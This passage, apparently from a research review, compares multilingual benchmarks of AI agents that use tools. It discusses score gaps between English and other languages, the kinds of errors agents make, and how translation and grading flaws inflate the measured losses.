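| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.1 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

For the strongest models, translating everything into Japanese lowers scores by a few points, and sometimes not at all. The airline domain has only 41 of these tasks, so ten points there is about four tasks. GLM-5.2 may have had an advantage, since Yano and colleagues used it to check that the tasks were solvable. Qwen3.5-9B, which solved between 72% and 83% of these tasks in English, lost at least 30 points in every domain. The effect of full translation therefore varies by model, so an average over three agents, as in *SEATauBench*, depends heavily on which three they are.

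Kimi-K3 lost between 14 and 37 points, and Yano and colleagues traced part of the loss to a single line of the prompt. That line, inherited from the English benchmark, instructed the model to produce output in JSON, a format for structured data. It led Kimi-K3 to send the customer JSON instead of an ordinary reply more often in Japanese than in English, which counts as a failure.

The Japanese study also raises doubts about the "everything" setting. When Yano and colleagues applied the translation method of *SEATauBench* to Japanese, many more runs in the shop failed because of the test itself, mainly because the tool descriptions were in Japanese while the tools still expected English values. The same mismatch could explain some of the 11-point loss and some of the wrong arguments in the shop.

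### The Arabic experiment

Kubrak and colleagues tested eight combinations of languages for the system prompt, request and function descriptions. Unlike the four settings above, these combinations allow a comparison for each part in which only that part's language changes.

The paper reports 784 experiments in one place and 672 in another, and gives the number of models as both four and five. The larger numbers are probably right. Two models ran in 16 conditions (the eight combinations, each with two ways of calling tools) and three ran in eight. That makes 56 conditions, which multiplied by 14 task types gives 784 experiments. Without one of the three models that ran in eight conditions, the total would be 672, so the smaller numbers look like they come from an earlier draft with four models.

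In 392 matched pairs that differed only in the language of the request, English did better in 350 and Arabic in 10, with 32 ties. For function descriptions, English did better in 322 pairs and Arabic in 37. The language of the system prompt made a statistically significant but small difference, with most results close to equal. A fourth comparison, limited to two Qwen models, found no significant difference between calling tools through the model's built-in feature and writing the call into ordinary text.

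These counts firmly establish the direction of each effect but not its size, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by forty. The paper's only average is the 5 to 10% loss for Arabic requests, which occurred with tools in either language. On tasks that require choosing among several tools or making several calls at once, accuracy was between 70 and 95% with English requests and between 50 and 75% with Arabic ones. Accuracy fell less on tasks that require only one call, or only a judgment of whether any tool is relevant. One model, gpt-oss-20b, scored zero in both languages on tasks with several simultaneous calls, so its score could not fall there, which lowers the average loss.

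Kubrak and colleagues also describe a "compounding" penalty, in which Arabic requests do even worse when the tools are in Arabic too. Writing A for accuracy, with the language of the request first and that of the tools second, a compounding penalty would mean that

A(English, Arabic) − A(Arabic, Arabic) > A(English, English) − A(Arabic, English)

The paper claims that switching the request to Arabic hurts performance more when the tool descriptions are already in Arabic. It supports this with a scatter plot in which the points for Arabic tools are level with or below those for English tools. But it gives no averages for the four combinations of request and tool language, so the two losses may simply add up. Either way, the results don't support the hope that a model would match an Arabic request more easily to an Arabic description.

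Arabic tool descriptions did much more consistent harm than the translated schemas in *SEATauBench*, but the two studies changed different things. In the Arabic study, the researchers translated function names and parameter details as well as descriptions. No software converted the model's values back to English, and the researchers don't list the accepted answers among the things they translated. If those answers stayed in English, a model that read an Arabic example and filled in an Arabic value would get no credit. Part of the harm could therefore be another case of argument language mismatch, caused here by the tool description.

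### The language of the answer

*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* tested twenty models on its benchmark, MTM-Bench. Each model received 90 short tasks in all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. In one task, a seminar is moved by a notice from a classroom on Tuesday to an online session an hour later. The model is told, in any of the three languages, to give only the final schedule, in Chinese. An answer passes if it has the right meaning, language and format.

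| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Content | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 2.9 (1.2 to 4.9) |
| Answer | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 11.3 (8.3 to 15.6) |

The language of the answer matters most by a wide margin, and a regression that controls for the model and the task gives nearly the same result. The language of the instruction hardly matters, and models did slightly better with Spanish or Chinese content than with English. The number of languages in a prompt also matters little. Success was 69.4% when only the answer had to be in a different language, and 70.5% when the instruction, content and answer were all in different languages.

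The result partly follows from the scoring, because a test that fails answers in the wrong language will be sensitive to the language it asks for. The rule is so strict that a Chinese answer containing "Room 327" fails because "Room" is English. But when the researchers relaxed the rule for a subset of answers, success in Spanish rose from 55% to 64%, Chinese hardly changed, and English remained far ahead at 90%. The share of answers with the right meaning was also lower in Spanish (89%) and Chinese (85%) than in English (94%). With a different judge model, the range for the answer fell from 11.3 points to 9.0, but the order of the three roles stayed the same.

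These are text tasks without tools, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. The ones most like filling in a tool argument involve extracting a short item from a text, such as a new deadline or a contact's name. On those tasks, Chinese answers scored as well as English ones (74.6% and 74.3%), probably because most of the answers were largely numbers, times or names. The difficulty is mainly in composing sentences, which an agent does when it replies to the user but seldom when it calls a tool.

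Scoring an agent on the final state of the database mostly misses poor replies, because an agent can make the right changes while addressing a Thai customer in English. In *SEATauBench*, how consistently an agent kept to the customer's language explained only 1.4% of the variation in pass^3. The one-point loss for translated dialogue therefore leaves out part of what a user experiences.

### Why the request costs more in one study than the other

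The most obvious difference is in the arguments. BFCL tasks often require free text taken from the request, whereas many of the values in *SEATauBench* are identifiers, such as order numbers, which look the same in every language. If translated dialogue led agents to pass on words in the customer's language, wrong arguments should have increased, but in the shop tasks they went from 8 to 7. The problem that dominates MLCL barely arises there, which is good evidence that the type of argument explains much of the disagreement.

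A second possible explanation is that an agent with several turns can recover from a bad call. The judge also counted minor errors, which did not affect the outcome. With the whole shop translated, there were on average 35 minor argument errors for every 41 critical ones. Exact match would have failed all 76, so final-state scoring is considerably more lenient. But with only the dialogue translated, minor argument errors averaged 9, against 5 in English. With so few errors to recover from, recovery can't explain much of why the loss was small in that setting.

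Four of the 14 task types in the Arabic study are conversations of several turns. Accuracy on these was often below 40% with English requests and often below 20% with Arabic ones, so the extra turns do not seem to have reduced the loss from using Arabic. The models may have been too weak at these tasks to benefit from extra turns.

The remaining possible explanation is that the two studies tested different models. They have none in common, and the Arabic study used smaller ones, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. The Japanese results show that a weak model can lose 30 points where a strong one loses very little, even under final-state scoring. Size may not be the deciding factor, though, because the best model in the Arabic study was one of the smallest, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. Its lead over the others was larger in Arabic than in English. Differences between models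 must therefore contribute, but they can't be the whole explanation, because in MLCL even GPT-5 made many more errors on fully translated requests.

The choice of languages is an unlikely cause, because Chinese had the most mismatches of any language in MLCL but lost only four points in *SEATauBench* when everything was translated.

None of these results separates the effect of the scoring method from that of the tasks, because exact match is always used with BFCL's free-text values and final-state scoring with shop or airline tasks. The distinction may not matter much to a developer. An agent that mainly handles order numbers can probably talk to customers in Vietnamese and complete nearly as many tasks as in English, while one that turns a customer's own words into search terms risks the failures that Luo and colleagues found.

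## How losses arise over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 98% of the time in English and 96% of the time in Hindi. If a task takes ten steps, all of them must succeed, and the steps are independent, the agent completes about 82% of tasks in English (0.98¹⁰) and 66% in Hindi (0.96¹⁰). The gap grows from two points per step to about 15 points per task.

The gap between English and Hindi peaks at about 25 points for tasks of 34 steps. It falls to 12 points by 100 steps, because the agent then completes only 13% of tasks in English and 2% in Hindi. The relative loss, meaning the gap as a share of the English score, keeps growing, from 19% at ten steps to 87% at 100. A small gap on a very hard test can therefore be a large relative loss.

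### Why the simple calculation fails

The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that failures are random, in which case a second or third attempt would usually succeed. But real agents often fail the same tasks on every attempt.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (*OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, 2026) ran seven agents three times on each of 640 tasks in English and ten other languages: Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Indonesian, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The tasks take place on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They used a language model to translate the requests, the app data and the expected answers, but not the tools.

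The table compares two agents' results over three runs with what their single-run success would predict if all tasks were equally hard.

| Agent and language | Single run | At least one of three: predicted | Actual | All three: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, English | 71% | 98% | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, other languages | 57% | 92% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
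| Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | 43% | 82% | 62% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, other languages | 36% | 73% | 53% | 5% | 19% |

In every row, the number of tasks the agent solves at least once is lower than predicted, and the number it solves on every attempt is higher. The agent can do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, in English as well as in other languages.

The language of a request can make an agent repeat the same failure across runs. In one of the test's tasks, the user says "Delete my contact from the US" but has two American contacts, so the agent should ask which one to delete. Claude Opus 4.7 handled this correctly in all three English runs and two of three Spanish ones, but in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian it deleted both contacts every time. These languages have no articles and don't require a plural ending, so the translated request could refer to one contact or several.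 The linguists who examined the case blame the translation, but an agent would face the same ambiguity if a Chinese speaker had written the request. If the agent settles on the wrong reading, it will fail the task even if it carries out the later steps reliably.

Other failures are closer to chance. In 3,615 combinations of a task and a language, Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded in all three English runs. In the other language, it succeeded every time in 61% of these combinations, sometimes in 27% and never in 12%. In another 1,048 combinations, all three English runs had failed. The agent still succeeded at least once in the other language in 31% of these, so three failed runs don't prove that an agent can't do a task.

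### The gap for seven agents

All seven agents did worse in other languages than in English. The table shows the share of tasks each agent solved at least once in three runs (pass@3), averaged over the ten other languages.

| Agent | English | Other languages | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 11% |
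| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 33% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest gap in points, but Claude Opus 4.7 has the smallest relative loss and solves far more tasks in every language. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B loses a third of its English score.

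Pass@3 is a lenient measure, and it understates the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 in particular. That model's gap is 14.0 points on single runs, compared with 7.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it grows to 17.5 when all three runs have to succeed. Outside English, Opus can still solve most tasks eventually, but much less consistently. Someone who can check the result and try again would notice a smaller loss than someone who needs the task done correctly the first time.

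The losses also depend on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two or three points on tasks where something changes partway through and the agent has to adapt. On ambiguous requests like the one about the contact, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 12 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14. Claude Opus 4.7 also lost 12.6 points on searches for information, even though searching was the easiest kind of task for every agent. Overall, losses were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi.

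More reasoning before each action doesn't remove the gap. Caciolai and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.7 in English, Italian, Japanese and Turkish at two high reasoning settings. The average gap at pass@3 was 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher. At the higher setting, the gap disappeared on tasks that require adapting to a change, but it was still 12.4 points on tasks that require a series of changes, and 18.9 in Japanese. Larger models in one Qwen family didn't have smaller gaps either.

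### More reading and a smaller share of changes

An agent's tool calls either read something, such as a list of messages, or change something, such as a calendar entry. Caciolai and colleagues compared the calls that three of the agents made on the same tasks in English and in other languages.

| Agent | Number of calls outside English | Share that change something: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
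| GPT-5.4 | 21.6% more | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Slightly fewer | 32.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi 2.6 | Slightly fewer | 29.3% | 28.0% |

All three agents spent a larger share of their calls on reading, especially searching for products and listing catalogues. The researchers interpret this as hesitation, with agents exploring for longer and committing to changes later and less decisively. However, the shift is only one to three percentage points. Changes also fell as a share of GPT-5.4's calls, but it made so many more calls in total that it made roughly 12% more changes (1.216 × 28.1 / 30.5 ≈ 1.12), while the other two agents made fewer.

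GPT-5.4 made more calls in every other language than in English, with 41% more in Hindi, 37% more in Spanish and 21% more in French, but the extra calls don't explain its failures. It made fewer extra calls on tasks where it did worse than in English (4.8 on average) than on tasks where it did as well (6.5). Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, made 11.0 fewer calls than in English on tasks where it did worse, and 3.6 more on the others.

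The researchers describe this as a sign of giving up early, which is plausible, but an earlier failure could also cause it. If a search for a contact finds nothing, an agent that would have sent that contact five emails has five fewer calls to make. An agent that misreads a long request as a short one also stops early without giving up.

The mix of tools changes much more between languages on individual tasks than in the overall totals, because opposite changes on different tasks cancel out. But an agent's tool use also varies between two English runs of the same task. The paper doesn't compare English runs with each other, so it's unclear how much of the change is ordinary variation.

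### Too many or too few actions

The test's grading software compares an agent's changes with a list of expected ones. It checks the number of actions, numerical values, and categories such as who is invited to a meeting. It uses an LLM judge to check the text of messages and replies. For each failed run, the researchers recorded which check failed first. The table shows how much each type of failure increased outside English, in percentage points of all runs.

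| First check failed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | +10.6 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Text of messages and replies | +6.2 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| Numerical values | +0.04 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| Categories | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| All failures | +17.0 | +9.3 | +11.1 |

Nearly all the extra failures are in the first two rows. Agents more often do too much or too little, or write an unacceptable message, but wrong numbers are hardly more common. Similarly, in *SEATauBench*, GPT-5-mini missed actions and broke guidelines far more often than it gave a wrong argument.

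The method may understate errors in values, though, because a run with both the wrong number of actions and a wrong date counts only under the first check it fails. The check on the number of actions is also strict. If an agent creates a calendar event, notices that it left out a guest, deletes the event and creates it again correctly, the calendar ends up right but the run fails because of the two extra changes. τ-bench's final-state scoring would have passed it. Part of the increase in the first row is therefore harmless, and Caciolai and colleagues attribute only about 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the agent.

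### Success in 23 languages

Kuang and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, published a broader test, BabelArena, in September 2026. Its 699 tasks come from four existing benchmarks and cover services such as food delivery, travel and shopping plans, customer support, and general office work. They ran five models three times on every task in 23 languages. The table gives single-run success by language group. For the first and last groups, it also gives ρ³, which is the share of tasks solved in all three runs divided by single-run success.

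| Model | High-resource | Medium | Low | Relative loss, high to low | ρ³, high | ρ³, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 21% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 12% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 19% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

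Every model scores lower as resources decline, by 6 to 10 points from the high-resource group to the low-resource group. The high-resource group averages English with Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, so this drop doesn't measure the gap between English and the low-resource languages. That gap is larger if English is the easiest of the seven, as it was for nearly every agent in the Meta test.

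The last two columns barely differ, so the models seem to become almost unable to do some tasks in low-resource languages while remaining about as dependable on the others. A user who retries a failed task in Khmer would then gain little. If each model had become more prone to random mistakes on every task, ρ³ should have fallen noticeably. For Claude Opus 4.8, it would have gone from 0.26 to 0.20 if all tasks were equally hard. Claude Opus 4.7 in the Meta test is an exception, since its ρ³ dropped from about 0.80 in English to 0.70 in the other languages.

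### Tool errors and unproductive loops

To find out how the failures differ, Kuang and colleagues took 1,600 failed runs from VitaBench, one of the four benchmarks, with 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. They used Gemini 3.7 Flash to pick the error most responsible for each failure, without giving it the agent's private reasoning.

The most common failure in all four languages was a wrong or incomplete final result. English and Chinese had a similar mix of failures. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share came from misused tools and from poor control of the task, especially loops in which the agent repeated a step without making progress. GPT-5.6 Terra had the largest share of tool errors of any model, at 27%, mostly calls it should have made but didn't.

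These are shares of failures, not counts of errors. If agents also fail more often in Thai and Tamil, as the averages for their groups suggest, tool errors and loops have increased in number too. Wrong final results make up a smaller share, but their number may have stayed the same or risen.

Only 3 to 5% of each model's failures were explicitly about language, such as a reply or tool argument in the wrong language. Tamil had the most, mainly because of tool arguments. Visible mix-ups between languages, like those that Luo and colleagues found in single calls, are therefore a small part of failures over many steps. Language could cause more failures than these, because some misunderstandings look like other kinds of error. If a model misunderstands a Tamil request and orders the wrong dish, for example, the run shows only a wrong result or an ignored instruction.

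### Searching again and again

On the shopping tasks in BabelArena, an agent can take dozens of extra steps if it repeats a search with poorly chosen words. The agent has to find several products in a catalogue and put them in a cart. The catalogue is in the user's language, and the search function ranks products by the words they share with the query.

| Model | Searches per run: English | Low-resource | Empty results: English | Low-resource |
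|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.7 | 10.4 | 9% | 54% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.5 | 14.2 | 6% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.4 | 21.9 | 7% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 30.3 | 17% | 69% |

Multiplying the columns shows that GPT-5.6 Terra made about five searches per run that returned products in both cases. Practically all of its additional searches found nothing, and the same is nearly true of Qwen3.7-Max. The other three models also made more searches that returned products, which suggests that these were often the wrong products.

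In one Telugu task, Qwen3.8-Max first searched the Telugu catalogue in English and found nothing. Only around its 160th call did it find the products it needed, using queries in Telugu. In total, it made 201 calls, including 158 searches, of which 126 returned nothing. In English, it needed 25 calls and five searches to fill the cart with the same four products. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar problem in Belarusian, where it searched 90 times for products that it found in English with four searches.

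Both runs passed, so final-state scoring records no loss, even though the agents made five to eight times as many calls as in English and a customer would have waited much longer. The examples also show another reason not to treat steps as independent. If an agent searches in a poorly chosen language, its next search is likely to fail for the same reason, but it can recover if it eventually changes its approach.

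The number of extra calls depends on the task. On VitaBench, which involves ordering and booking through conversation, the models made between 7% fewer and 13% more calls in low-resource languages than in English. On the shopping tasks, they made 31% to 80% more. Kuang and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from having to search a catalogue, and the share of empty results supports this.

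### Drifting into English

Agents working in another language sometimes start writing to the user in English. Kuang and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash check whether everything an agent wrote for the user in a run was in the right language, apart from names, codes and required labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 99% of runs in high-resource languages and 84% in low-resource ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed in 90% and 87%. The pass rate was 4 to 15 points lower in low-resource languages for all five models.

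In a sample of 2,000 runs with inconsistent language, 91% of the switches were into English. Most were brief, such as "Let me check the weather now" before a tool call. The problem was worst on travel and shopping plans, where 57% to 90% of runs passed, depending on the model. In 13 of 20 responses checked by hand, the agent had put an English sentence before the plan.

The measure is strict, since a single sentence in English fails the whole run. Most of these users probably still get a usable plan in their own language. Drifting into English is also a separate problem from failing the task. In all three groups, GPT-5.6 Terra kept to the user's language best but completed fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.8.

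### Websites in Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic

Multilingual tests of agents in interactive settings were narrower in 2025. X-WebAgentBench (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) has 2,800 instructions in 14 languages, but they all concern a single shopping site, as Monjur and colleagues point out. According to Caciolai and colleagues, Ticket-Bench (2025) adapts a customer-service test to six European locales.

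*LOWAGENT* (October 2026) tests agents on six websites: a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car market, a railway booking site, a government portal and an airline. Each site has 75 text tasks, in English and four other languages. The agent receives each page as text with numbered links and forms, and takes one action at a time, up to a limit of 30 or 40. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent passes them by reporting that they can't be done. The table gives the cross-lingual gap in percentage points.

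| Model | English score | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 6.6 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 8.9 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 14.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 10.4 | 14.4 | 15.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 12.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 18.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1% | 8.7 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 11.6 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 34.5 |
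| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |

Amharic is the hardest language for every model except GPT-6 Luna. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B, lose 33 to 35 points in it. gpt-oss-20b still completes 31% of the tasks, about half its English score, while Llama 3.1 8B completes only 6%, which is 84% below its English score. Gemma 3 4B seems to lose the fewest points only because its English score is so low. The 6.7 points it loses in Amharic are more than half of that score.

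GPT-6 Luna falls further below its English score than the older GPT-5.6 Luna does in three of the four languages. The models attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points could be chance, but there is no sign that the newer model has a smaller gap. GPT-6 Luna's loss in Urdu comes mostly from two sites. Its score fell from 91% in English to 44% in Urdu in the shop, and from 89% to 61% on the airline site, but was 87% in both languages on the forum. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 92% of the shop tasks in Urdu, so the Urdu shop itself works.

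In an example Monjur and colleagues give from the Bengali shop, the agent finds the right page and searches for the product. But it skips the price filter, which it applies in English, so it picks an item that costs too much.

All eight models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which for most of them meant no reasoning. More reasoning might raise their scores, but Claude Opus 4.7's results at high settings suggest that it wouldn't close the gap with English, although Opus 4.7 is a much stronger model and was tested in different languages. Training on some of the tasks helped two of the open models, more so in the four non-English languages than in English.

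### Pop-ups as two extra steps

Monjur and colleagues also repeated the text tasks with two interruptions, both in the language of the site. The agent first has to close a cookie notice. On the next page, an advertisement invites it to install an app, with the install link placed above "No thanks". If the agent chooses to install, it leaves the site and fails the task. The agent gets two extra actions to deal with the interruptions.

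The arithmetic at the start of the section implies that if agents handle the pop-ups equally well in every language, their scores should all fall by the same proportion. The gap in points between English and other languages would then shrink, even though the pop-ups were no easier outside English. The table therefore gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the six sites.

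| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 92% | 93% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58% | 63% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13% | 21% | 25% | 23% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 48% | 56% | 52% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 86% | 80% | 64% | 7% |

Pop-ups greatly reduce task completion, but they don't generally widen the gap between English and other languages. In five of the eight models tested, scores fell by the most points in English. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model without pop-ups, fell from 86% to 11% in English. GPT-6 Luna's scores fell much less, and they fell less in the other four languages than in English. With pop-ups, it completed 64% of tasks in English, 65% in Amharic, 68% in Bengali and 69% in Hindi, which eliminated the gap in those three languages.

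There are exceptions. Llama 3.1 8B kept almost none of its score in Amharic, and gpt-oss-20b kept a third there but half in English. These two models also had the largest losses in Amharic without pop-ups, so they may have been unable to read the notices. But a weak grasp of the language doesn't always make an extra step harder. Gemma 3 12B kept 77% of its score in Amharic and only 33% in English. The paper doesn't explain why, but an agent that understands an advertisement less well may also be less likely to accept its offer.

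### Misreading a language and losing track between languages

Every task in the tests above uses mainly one language, apart from the tools, but office work often mixes several. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) contains 67 workplace tasks, which average 3.4 files and 2.3 languages each. An agent might get instructions in Korean, machine logs in Chinese and a procedures manual in English, and have to write a report in a particular language. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

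The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In a comprehension error, the agent misreads a figure or a name in the source language and never recovers. In a coordination error, it reads everything correctly, but over many steps what it writes in the other language gradually stops matching the source, although each step looks reasonable. For instance, an agent might correctly read in a Chinese log that a valve failed, but translate the valve's name differently in its notes and in a table, and then report two faulty parts. Coordination errors develop over several steps, so a test of single calls can't find them.

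Li and colleagues attribute the poor German results of two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to poor comprehension. Their main example of poor coordination is Claude Opus 4.7 running in OpenClaw, one of four programs they used to connect models to tools. It scored 0.23 on Spanish tasks and 0.33 on German ones in OpenClaw, but 0.58 and 0.69 on the same tasks in Claude Code, another of the four programs. The model evidently understands Spanish and German, so poor comprehension can't be the main reason for its lower scores in OpenClaw.

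That argument rules out one cause but doesn't establish the other, because the connecting program could have failed in some way unrelated to language. The samples are also tiny, with four Spanish tasks and three German ones, and one completely failed German task would produce about the 0.36 difference. The paper gives no count of either type of error. Its text also attributes one of its comprehension examples, a score of 0.39, to Russian, but the table lists it under Vietnamese.

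The scores also don't measure a cross-lingual gap, because each language has different tasks, with ten in English, 13 in Korean and only one in Arabic. A low German score may mean that the German tasks are hard. It is still useful to distinguish misreadings from inconsistent translations, because they probably call for different remedies. Better knowledge of a language would reduce misreadings, while a record of how the agent has translated each name and term might help it stay consistent.

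*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model that runs on a user's own device, evaluates language skills such as translation separately from the ability to carry out tasks in other languages. It concludes that translation quality poorly predicts how well a model works as an agent. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent fluent in Turkish will complete a long task in Turkish.

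### The newest models

A limited search of research papers found no non-English results for agents using GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, though the companies' own documents may contain some.

The closest evidence is for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series as Fable 5.2. In Japanese, Yano and colleagues found that it completed 90.7% of airline tasks, 84.5% of shop tasks and 99.4% of phone-company tasks, the best overall result of the 18 models they tested. They report no English scores for it, so the size of any drop from English to Japanese is unknown. Because no score can exceed 100%, the drop is at most 0.6 points on the phone-company tasks, but it could be as large as 9.3 points on the airline tasks and 15.5 on the shop tasks.

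## How much of the measured gap comes from the tests

Part of any cross-lingual gap can come from faults in the test, such as inconsistent translation. For example, a translation program might write "water bottle" as पानी की बोतल in a customer's exchange request but as वॉटर बॉटल in the shop's database. Both are good Hindi, but an agent that searches for the customer's words finds nothing, and the test records a failure caused mostly by the translation.

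Such faults are likely when a program translates each piece of text separately, because an ordinary word often has several correct translations. Kuang and colleagues measured this on 40 tasks that they translated into Chinese in three ways.

| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks where the software behaved differently | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text translated separately | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
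| One fixed translation for each shared term | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Fixed terms, checks by three models, human review | 2.5% | 0% | 3.35 |

A broken reference is a name that no longer matches between parts of the test. For the third column, the researchers performed equivalent actions in the English and Chinese versions and compared the results. Fixed terms alone repaired five of the eight tasks with broken references, and the full method, BabelFlow, left only one unrepaired.

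With 40 tasks, the true rate for BabelFlow could still be as high as 13%, and Chinese is one of the easier languages to check. BabelArena covers 23 languages, but human experts rated samples of the text only in the seven high-resource ones, where the average was 4.28 out of 5. GPT-5.6 Sol, also one of the three checking models, rated the rest and gave the medium-resource group 4.02 and the low-resource group 3.91. Worse translations may therefore explain some of the lower scores in low-resource languages.

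### Mismatched names in a translated shop

In *SEATauBench*, 2,849 of the 14,890 items in the translated orders were named differently in the catalogue. The share was 28% in Vietnamese and 5% in Filipino. Yet 91% of the shop tasks in Vietnamese were solved by at least one agent in at least one run, compared with 85% in Filipino. The mismatches seldom made a task impossible, perhaps because agents could identify products by number. They also can't explain most of the wrong arguments in the translated shop, because these were about equally common in all five languages.

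Native speakers reviewed between 167 and 254 of the roughly 1,300 pieces of text in each language. Four of the 1,004 pieces they reviewed in total had an error that could change the correct action. All five languages passed a statistical check designed to reject a translation if at least 5% of its texts had such errors.

Each task depends on many texts, however. If 1% of texts were faulty and each task used 20 of them, about 18% of tasks would contain a fault. The reviewers also compared each text with its English original, which doesn't reveal whether another text uses a different name for the same product. In a later release, the researchers corrected the faults they had found, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version.

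They also inspected 16 cases in which agents solved a task in English but never in translation, and attributed the failures mainly to missed steps. All 16 seem to come from the phone company, since the results there imply exactly 16 such cases and the missed steps involve mobile data and Wi-Fi calling. The inspection therefore doesn't explain the larger losses in the other two services. In the shop, for example, the share of tasks solved at least once fell from 96% in English to 83% in Indonesian.

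### When event titles became job titles

A single mistranslated word can also change what the user is asking for. In one task from Caciolai and colleagues, the user asks about calendar events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". Claude Opus 4.7 solved it in all three English runs. The translation program translated "titles" as "job titles" (*cargos* in Spanish, 职位 in Chinese and 役職 in Japanese). The agent filtered by job title, found nothing, and failed all three runs in each of those languages.

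In these nine failures the agent did what the request asked, so they are not evidence that it is bad at Spanish, Chinese or Japanese. The Indonesian version had the same error, with *gelar* (a person's title) instead of *judul* (the title of a work or event), but the agent guessed the intended meaning and passed every time.

In another task, the user wants a list of cities "I booked a cab to this month". The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions dropped the "to", and the agent included a city where a ride had started.

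### Dividing the gap by cause

To find out how common such faults are, Caciolai and colleagues had a language model label the causes of failure in a sample of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs. The model compared each run with a successful English run of the same task. It labeled a failure as a translation error if the translation had changed the correct action, even if the agent then made a mistake because of it. It labeled a failure as a grading error if the agent had acted correctly but the grading software rejected the result. It labeled the rest as agent errors. The researchers left out crashed runs, which were 8.5% of the total.

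| Cause | Tasks that always failed outside English | Tasks that sometimes failed | Combined estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | 33% | 75% | 55.4% (50.3 to 60.7) |
| Translation defect | 59% | 12% | 34.5% (29.5 to 39.1) |
| Grading error | 8% | 13% | 10.1% (7.1 to 13.5) |

The first two columns differ because a mistranslated word is present in every run, while an agent's mistake may occur in only one. A researcher who looks only at tasks that always fail will therefore find mostly translation defects. The combined estimate weights the two kinds of task by their number of failed runs. The published shares imply that slightly over half of the failed runs came from tasks that failed only sometimes.

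The intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling tasks, not from wrong labels or the choice of what to count, both of which may make the agent's share too high. Some of the agent "failures" are harmless corrections that only the strict count of actions penalises.

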